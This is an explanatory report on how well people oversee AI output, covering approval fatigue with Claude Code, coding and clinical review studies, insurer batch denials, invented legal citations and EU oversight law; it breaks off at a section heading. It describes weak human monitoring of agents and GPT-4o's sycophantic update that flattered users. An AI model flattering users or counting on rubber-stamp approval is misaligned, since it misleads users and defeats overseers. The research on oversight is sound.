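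The reasons people gave for not checking correspond closely to the quantities in Lijo's model. Some used AI only for unimportant things, so an error would do little harm. Others said that checking would use up the time they hoped to save. Some trusted the answers, including people who had checked at first and stopped as they gained experience. Stopping is sensible if their checks were thorough, but if they checked only what looked wrong, they would have underestimated the error rate because they missed errors in answers that looked right.

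### Approving a coding agent's actions

Companies that run AI agents can record what people do instead of asking them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the many requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People approved 93% of requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

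A high approval rate does not prove that people are approving requests without checking them, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If five commands in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them.

Anthropic also tested people on commands known to be dangerous, and the results are much stronger evidence. According to an account on the website Hyrax, the testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that screens commands in auto mode caught 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its subscription plans, so it had an interest in the comparison. The catch rates don't show how many safe commands the testers or the classifier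 would have blocked.

The decline within a session resembles the loss of attention in long monitoring tasks, but people may also have lowered their estimate of the risk. After 50 requests without visible trouble, it is natural to conclude that the agent is safe, even for someone who has unknowingly approved a dangerous command.

Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. The rejection rate alone can't establish this, since plans may be unwanted much more often than commands are dangerous. But one decision about a plan covers many later steps, so a few minutes spent checking it can matter more than the same time spent checking individual commands.

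Experienced users also seem to pay less attention to individual commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, published before auto mode became the default. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned when to look more closely, or they may have given the agent harder tasks in which more went wrong.

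## Where reviewers lose an error, from first look to correction

People who approve commands by reflex miss errors because they do not look. Most of the 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of programming with an AI agent, did look, and they still missed more than half of the silent defects. The researchers recorded what each person did after the agent wrote its code, so they could tell where in the review a missed defect got through.

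### The steps between a check and a repair

Each participant completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them, contained a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two. Participants could submit a solution only after it passed a set of automatic tests, and the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent.

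The table follows the 71 tasks that had a silent defect and a recorded outcome.

| Step | Tasks that got this far | Why others stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 | 6 relied on the tests alone |
| A check aimed at a particular requirement | 40 | 23 had only general checks |
| A result that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 had checks aimed at the wrong requirement |
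| Recognition of the defect | 30 | 5 had a revealing result that the person misread |
| A working repair | 26 | 4 had a repair that failed |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which brings the total to 28, or 39%.

One task shows what each step requires. The agent had to write a function that calculates a member's balance by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancellations. The defective version ignored refunds as well. Someone who reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to "check" its code, might have learned nothing. Testing a cancelled charge was better because it checked a real requirement, but the code handled cancellations correctly. Entering, for example, a $50 charge and a $50 refund exposed the defect, because the balance should be zero and the program gives $50. The participant then had to notice that $50 was wrong, change the code,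 and test it again.

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced a result that could have exposed the defect. In the largest group, 23 misses, the participant checked something without looking for a particular error. Lijo's model, in which every extra minute of checking gives another chance of finding the error, does not fit these cases well, because someone can rerun the supplied example for an hour without ever entering a refund. Asking the agent to check can have the same weakness. One participant copied the instructions into the chat and asked the agent to handle edge cases, leaving the agent to decide what could go wrong. By contrast, another participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, which the program had to treat alike, and found the defect by testing a mix.

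In nine tasks, the participant's own results showed the defect, but it remained in the code because the participant misread the results or could not make the repair work.

The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect in nine of 12 tasks, but they fixed another defect in only one of 12. In that task, a program meant to merge overlapping classes in a timetable also merged back-to-back ones, such as a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. To expose the defect, a person had to try two classes like these. The study does not report how often participants "repaired" code that was already correct.

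Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three solutions. They were no more likely to make an additional check (92% and 91%), but more of their checks concerned a particular requirement (63%, up from 50%), and they recognised the defect more often (54%, up from 31%). One participant concluded from the results that the questions might contain a trap. Practice may explain some of the improvement. At work, people seldom find out so soon about the errors they have missed.

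### Confidence, time and a recent failure

Participants rated how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that each solution met all the requirements. When they missed a defect, they still chose 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it, so a manager could not use these ratings to decide which solutions need a second reviewer. The poor results from the first half of the session did not noticeably lower participants' confidence.

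People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect, and one said the opposite.

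Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing and retesting the code, which only people who noticed a defect had to do, so the difference does not show that another five minutes would have prevented many of the misses. The timetable task also took longer on average than the refund task (8.7 minutes against 6.1), although almost nobody found its defect. Some participants kept their checks short on purpose. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes, and Lijo's model implies that little checking may be a reasonable choice in that case.

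Participants also paused more in successful reviews. They spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. Software that measures a reviewer's diligence by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate the better reviews as less diligent. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

The researchers also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after the failure, but in only one of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They took this as a hint that a failure makes people more attentive only briefly, and that a single success is enough to end the effect.

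However, the figure of one in 11 (9%) comes from only six people. The explanation is also less convincing because participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The 50% rate right after a failure is not much higher than 39%, so most of the contrast comes from those six people's unusually poor results.

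### Other reviewers, other errors

In a study by Dong and colleagues, experts caught 44% of the wrong scores planted among an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of the scores that were two points off on a five-point scale, 41% of those three points off, and 55% of those four points off, the largest error possible.

After seeing the AI's scores, the experts could revise the scores they had given independently. They revised 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own ratings. An expert whose own score was sound should keep it when the AI's is wrong, so this is not necessarily a failure. But the final scores are a poor record of the review, because they don't show which of the AI's judgements the experts rejected.

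When reviewers edit a draft before it is sent, any error they leave in reaches the recipient. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors. This narrow range suggests that no single, unusually difficult draft caused the poor average.

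*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, even though an omission leaves nothing wrong on the page to notice. In the paper's own tests, AI reviewers did worse on omissions. Eight designs of AI reviewer scored pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one flawed. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, they scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When a fact was missing, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

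Rewording the instructions helped the AI reviewers little, but they improved when they first listed the facts that the doctor and patient had established in conversation, then looked for each one in the note. This replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a specific question about each fact. One version of the method still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6% of the intact ones.

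Biro's study was a simulation, and people may be more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials, clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. But these edits don't show that clinicians caught errors, since a clinician can shorten a reply and make it friendlier but leave a wrong dose in it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence from a project in African primary care. Of 115 actively harmful recommendations that an AI system made there, 67 reached the final clinical record, so the staff had kept out 42%.

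### Errors in a long collaboration

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) follows one scientist who directed a team of AI agents at an X-ray laboratory. A lead agent passed instructions to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and reported the results. Nobody planted errors in the experiments. The researchers used language models to search the complete transcripts of three experiments for corrections and to identify who made each error, who first caught it and who fixed it.

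| Experiment | Specialists' errors caught by the scientist | Lead agent's errors caught by the scientist |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 24 (12%) | 12 of 53 (23%) |
| Second | 8 of 64 (12%) | 4 of 73 (5%) |
| Third | 15 of 57 (26%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |

These shares describe how the work of catching errors was divided, not how good the scientist was at it. The transcripts show an error only if somebody corrected it, so the totals omit errors that everyone missed. Including them would make the scientist's shares smaller. On the other hand, the agents often corrected an error first, and the scientist might have noticed some of those errors later.

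The scientist often caught errors by looking at results rather than code. In the third experiment, the scientist had allowed the instrument to move in steps as small as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on a plot of the measurements that the positions still lay on a grid of 0.05 mm. The setting was correct but had no effect, so an agent that checked only the setting would have had no reason to suspect a fault. One of the specialist agents then found the fault in the program and repaired it.

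This example also shows how a team can divide the steps that each programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* had to complete alone. In 59% to 68% of the corrections, at least two participants were involved in making, catching or fixing the error. The scientist hardly ever made the repair. A reviewer who can't fix the code can therefore still be useful if someone else on the team can fix it.

### Rejecting an answer and correcting it

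When a reviewer leaves the repair to an AI system, the result depends on what the reviewer tells it. Chen and colleagues had AI systems manage patients' cases step by step, using only the information available at each point. In 150 cases where a system had made an error, they continued from the same point in different ways. In one version, they told the system only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, they described the problem, gave the right action and explained why.

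The bare rejection resolved the error in 24.8% of cases, and the full correction did so in 73.6%. But after a full correction, the system was also more likely to make a new, unrelated decision that could harm the patient. This happened within the next two decisions in 30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. Only 39.6% of the corrected cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new danger.

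Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept using corrections that new test results had made out of date. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it. A language model drafted the corrections, so the experiment also doesn't show how well a busy doctor's corrections would work. A reviewer who has caught and explained an error still has to check what the system does next.

### What expertise changes

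In the coding study, participants who were better at Python fixed more silent defects. Those who often delegated work to AI agents were not measurably more thorough or successful than those who seldom did. Python beginners were not correspondingly less confident, so they had no clear sign that the code was beyond their ability to check.

Two experiments with medical images allow a closer look at expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*,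 nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are artery bulges that can burst. They read each scan once with AI and once without, and the AI sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there.

The table compares these results with those of the programmers. The last two columns show how often readers gave a scan the lowest suspicion rating when the AI's finding was false.

| Experience | Silent defects fixed | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | Same scans, with a false AI finding |
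|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 17% | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Middle | 39% | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Most | 57% | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

The least and most experienced mammogram readers differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by more than 25 when they were wrong. A hospital whose AI is usually right would therefore see little difference between novices and veterans in its overall accuracy figures, and would have to look at the cases where the AI was wrong to learn how much experience matters.

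In the mammogram study, readers who gave a wrong rating despite a right suggestion had rejected that suggestion, so the least experienced group had a false-alarm rate of about 20%. Readers who gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion had also rejected the suggestion, so this group's catch rate was at least 19.8%. It could be higher, because some readers may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating. If few did, the group rejected right and wrong suggestions about equally often, which is the pattern of rubber-stamping. The most experienced group had a catch rate of at least 45.5% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%, so they clearly had some ability to tell wrong suggestions from right ones. They still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

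The brain-scan study also tested its readers without AI, a comparison the mammogram figures lack. Without AI, the three groups did about equally well, so the false findings, not a general lack of skill, explain why the inexperienced readers did worse. But each of the study's percentages comes from only 30 readings, and with nine readers in all, one unusually careful or careless person could change a group's result considerably. The coding study is also small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. All three studies found the same pattern, so skill in the task probably helps people resist a wrong suggestion, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

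Reviewers also need expertise in the right subject. One of the biology videos in Dong and colleagues' study wrongly stated that cells copy their DNA in the first phase of meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells do this before meiosis begins. The AI judge found the error, but all 12 experts, who had teaching experience but were not necessarily biologists, accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone. One expert commented that they did not know enough to judge it.

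### When experts disagree about what is an error

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which decisions are wrong, and for many decisions experts do not agree. Chen and colleagues asked ten people with clinical backgrounds whether each of the same 50 AI decisions could cause moderate or severe harm. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.16, where chance would give 0. In the main part of the study, where three people rated each decision, agreement on a similar scale was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but only 0.28 on how clinically sound the decisions were and 0.23 on how much harm they could do.

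A small calculation shows what this does to a catch rate. Suppose two clinicians are equally good, each judges a share p of decisions to be harmful, and their agreement is κ. If the first clinician's judgements serve as the answer key, the second will appear to have

catch rate = p + κ(1 − p)

false-alarm rate = p(1 − κ)

With p at 25% and κ at 0.16, the second clinician's catch rate is 37% and the false-alarm rate is 21%. The first clinician would get the same rates if the two swapped roles, so these figures don't show that the second is careless or poorly trained. A low catch rate on such decisions may reflect disagreement about what counts as an error, in which case more attention from the reviewer would not raise it.

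Chen and colleagues dealt with this by taking the middle of three ratings and referring the most disputed decisions, 23% of the total, to a senior physician. This gives a usable standard, but another hospital's senior physicians might set a different one.

Planting errors does not fully solve this problem, because a deliberate change is not always a clear error. Dong and colleagues replaced 34 of the AI judge's scores but later discarded eight, either because the experts had not agreed on the right score or because recognising the error required knowledge from outside the video. Their 44% catch rate therefore applies to comparatively clear errors. When the experts scored the videos alone, their agreement was only 0.38, so routine work of this kind probably contains many scores that one expert would reject and another would accept.

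Written criteria can make experts more consistent, at least on narrower questions. Fox and colleagues used a written scale to grade the seriousness of errors in clinical notes. When two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, applied it to 32 errors, they matched the study's grades in 25 cases and were one grade off in the other seven. But others had already found those errors, whereas a reviewer first has to decide whether there is an error at all. Chen and colleagues' raters had to make that decision, and they agreed poorly even though they, too, had written definitions for every level of their scale.

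## When human approval becomes a formality in institutions

Most of the reviewers described so far were in experiments, where rejecting an answer had few consequences for them. In an institution, the employer decides how long a reviewer has for each case, what else the reviewer can look at, who has to agree to a rejection, and whether anyone finds out later that an approval was wrong. Under bad enough conditions, even a capable expert's approval is only a formality. A US child-welfare hotline and a US health insurer had very different results.

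### Screeners who overrode faulty risk scores

When someone calls the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners a program that uses public records to estimate how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. The program turns these estimates into a score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for removal is 18 or higher, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

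A fault in the program then created an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the program overlooked parts of some families' histories and displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the displayed ones. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the program's introduction. Screeners who simply followed the displayed score would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often, even when the correct scores differed.

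Screeners did not simply follow the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations support these choices, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners did less well with scores that were too high, and investigated those cases less often only when the displayed score was near the top of the scale.

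Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with the "mandatory" label and 57% of those that should not have had it, so they rejected 43% of the wrong labels and slightly less than 34% of the right ones. The difference is modest, but rejecting a correctly calculated label is not necessarily a mistake, because the score measures only the long-term risk to the children, and a screener may know from the call that a visit is unnecessary.

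The screeners took the program into account. Among cases whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the program was introduced to 71% afterwards. But they had also heard the call, and they could look up the family's records in the county's data system, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider all of these factors important, but they could not vary the conditions to find out which mattered most. They also ask whether screeners hired after the program was introduced would do as well.

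Screeners could make good decisions from a family's records without noticing that the score was wrong, so the fault could go undiscovered. The program displayed only the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found the fault if they had also seen the inputs. But they add that screeners might instead have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped consulting the original records, making the errors harder to catch.

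### Doctors who signed denials in batches

The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It listed tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered each one necessary. If a claim did not match the list, the system sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the denial. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

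At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One director signed 121,000 of them. At a minute each, that would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The savings depended on this speed. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims.

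Cigna also sent each director a monthly scorecard with the number of PxDx cases they had handled. The directors got less information about their mistakes. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. If patients with a wrongly denied claim appeal no more often than others, Cigna never learns of 95 of every 100 wrong denials. An appeal may also go to someone other than the director who denied the claim. When a physician in Maryland appealed the denial of his $350 vitamin D test, a different director upheld it because the physician's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

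This evidence doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. A former executive who helped design the system said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. In a ProPublica follow-up, a congressional committee chair pointed out that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. But those denials came from a different process, which decides on care in advance, and patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

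Cigna called the first article "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx was built to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document summarising both sides' positions, Cigna says that the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial. It calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate, without giving another, and says that directors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already summarised the medical evidence. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

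Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 over its use of algorithms to deny health claims. In March 2025 the judge dismissed three of the six plaintiffs and the claim for unpaid benefits, but let the claims for breach of Cigna's duty to its members and for unfair competition proceed. The health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was deciding only whether the complaint was plausible, not whether its allegations were true.

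A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, and two remain. That month both sides proposed a new schedule in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The patients would ask by 29 October for permission to represent everyone in their position, and the last motions would be due in May 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

Cigna's directors formally had more authority than the screeners, who needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label. The screeners still rejected a third of those labels. They had time to look at the case, and they had evidence that the program had not already processed. By ProPublica's account, the directors had neither. The two institutions differ in many other ways, including who saves money when a reviewer agrees with the program, so the comparison can't show which condition led the screeners to disagree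 with it.

### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

Some lawyers file briefs that cite cases an AI system invented, even though they have the authority to change every word, can look up every case, and risk a penalty if one does not exist. In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected 2,334 cases worldwide that involve material invented by AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of these involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

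New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models, so the decline is not evidence that lawyers check more. The database also can't be used to measure how common the problem is. It covers cases in which generative AI produced the invented material, and Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the total number of fake citations must be larger.

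Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), they found that about 6% of citations were defective each year, with no jump after chatbots became common. They warn that AI-invented citations are very hard to tell from human typing errors at this scale, so a real increase in inventions could be hidden among ordinary mistakes. Lawyers were also signing filings with defective citations years before chatbots became common.

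An invented case is one of the easiest errors to catch, because a free online search shows whether the case exists. The lawyers who missed one could have run that search but did not. Other errors take more work to catch. Hicks points out that someone has to read a real case to learn whether it supports the argument, and that only a lawyer who knows the client can tell whether a brief wrongly concedes a point.

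Court cases have a safeguard that Cigna's denials mostly lacked, an opponent who benefits from finding mistakes. But mistakes that are caught may still not be properly corrected. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents reported invented quotations and false descriptions of cases in a brief. The next day, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions.

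### Teachers who checked a colleague or an algorithm

People may check less if they feel that a machine shares the responsibility. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how the supposed source of an error affects how people correct it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that the mark came from a colleague, and others that it came from an algorithm. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were right. The list showed four right answers for some teachers, making the fair mark 8, and one for others, making it 2.

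When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague gave final marks an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for those who believed it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, its source made no significant difference (1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an algorithm).

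The teachers were more reluctant to overrule an algorithm than a colleague, but only when the algorithm graded strictly. Goulas and colleagues think that strictness makes an algorithm look competent. Teachers who rated the grader as more able and more responsible corrected less of its error. However, they gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying that choice.

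The source of the mark mattered less than the mark itself. The mark was three points off, and on average the teachers removed only about half of that error when it was too harsh and less than half when it was too generous, even though the list in front of them made the fair mark easy to work out. No real student's grade depended on the answer, so teachers may be more careful at work, but they would seldom have such a list there.

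### Testers whose doubts did not stop a release

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI says that some expert testers who used the model before the release had felt its behaviour was "slightly off". The results of its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, and the company had not asked its testers to look for it.

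OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call", according to FXStreet (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake in the process was letting automatic tests and user trials "overrule those vibe checks".

The users' approval was weak evidence against the testers' concern, because people tend to like flattery, at least at first. The concern looks right in hindsight, but OpenAI does not say how often testers have similar doubts about models that turn out to be fine. If this happens with most releases, the company can't stop for every doubt. It could still decide in advance how to respond to one, such as by delaying the release until someone finds the cause. In Allegheny County, a screener who disagreed with a mandatory label knew whom to ask and could get the decision changed, whereas OpenAI's testers could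 report a doubt but others decided whether it mattered.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses several of these conditions. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4), overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

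These rules cover authority and training but set no minimum time per case or minimum catch rate. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* stresses that a human must be able to override the system, not merely be present. An insurer could give its doctors an override button and a training course and still send them more cases than they could read.

The start date for the duties on high-risk systems has also moved. The Act, passed in 2024, originally set August 2026 for most of them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, from September 2026, gives 2 December 2026 as the date for the Act's transparency duties and describes them as the earlier duties, which implies that the oversight duties do not apply yet.

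Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid the rule by adding a person who signs everything. European data-protection authorities have said since 2018 that token human involvement does not count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

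In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person makes the final decision, if that person mostly follows the score. The court did not say how much reliance counts as strong, and a high rate of agreement with the score would not be enough to show it.

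*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts the two laws. Article 22 seems to require a person to take part in each decision, while Article 14 requires effective supervision, which may come from someone who watches the system and steps in when necessary. A person can take part in every decision without overseeing anything, and a supervisor who reads only a few cases but can stop the system may give better protection.

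Supervision of this kind is harder when an AI agent takes many actions in a row. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14(4) assumes a degree of control that is difficult to establish over agents. Reviewing an agent's work afterwards comes too late to stop an email or a money transfer. If a person has to approve such steps in advance, the agent may spend much of its time waiting, which gives the organisation a reason to require fewer approvals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that holds back only the action awaiting approval and whatever depends on it, while the agent continues with the rest.

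The same paper cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Fear of blame did not make every lawyer check citations, even though checking was easy. It is even less likely to help a reviewer who has neither the time nor the information to find the error. Having someone else to blame may also lead the institution to neglect other safeguards.

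### Whether oversight rules can protect bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies also cause harm. A government agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising that a person will have the final say, which gives the public a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can blame the person who approved the decision.

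Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency adopts the system. This would shift the burden of proof from critics to the agency, which would have to show that its reviewers catch errors. Green does not conclude that governments should remove the person and let the algorithm decide.

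*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, is more optimistic. It treats oversight as a job that an organisation has to design and evaluate, with particular people assigned and trained to do it. It defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm rarer and less severe, including harm caused by the overseers' own interventions. The work can be divided among several people or organisations, so it need not depend on one tired reviewer. The paper also acknowledges that oversight can't deal with every risk. Training and authority may not be enough if the work is dull or seems pointless. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers need to be motivated and to find their work meaningful.

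Allegheny County is a counterexample to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, though not to Green's weaker claim that they mostly can't. It only partly supports the optimists, because the county relied on screeners to correct wrong scores before anyone had tested whether they could. Both sides want evidence that oversight works. Without such evidence, Green would keep the system out of use, while an organisation that follows the framework could introduce the system and improve the oversight as it learns.

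An insurer could collect this evidence fairly easily by slipping 50 test claims into ordinary batches. Each claim would have a code that triggers a denial and a patient file that justifies payment. If the insurer's doctors caught 45, their true catch rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. If they caught none, it would almost certainly be below 8%. The insurer could then repeat the test with new claims, giving the doctors unlimited time but not the patient files. If they still caught none, more time alone would not be enough, because the screen did not show the information they needed.

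## Which aids help people catch more errors

Some reviewers miss errors even when the evidence is on their screen, and designers have tried to help them with aids such as suggested answers and explanations. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much room there is for improvement and whether two such aids achieve it. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a chatbot is being deceptive. At least three people answered each question in each version of the experiment, and the study used their most common answer.

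Without help, people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly. On 12.7% of all questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two answers to use would score 78.0%. That score includes lucky guesses, because a person who guesses on a yes-or-no question that Sonnet got wrong will be right half of the time.

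In practice, nobody knows in advance whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. Shi and colleagues tested rules that chose between the two based on how confident the person and the AI each were, in 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and aid. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight, it scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the AI.

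### Candidate answers and subtasks

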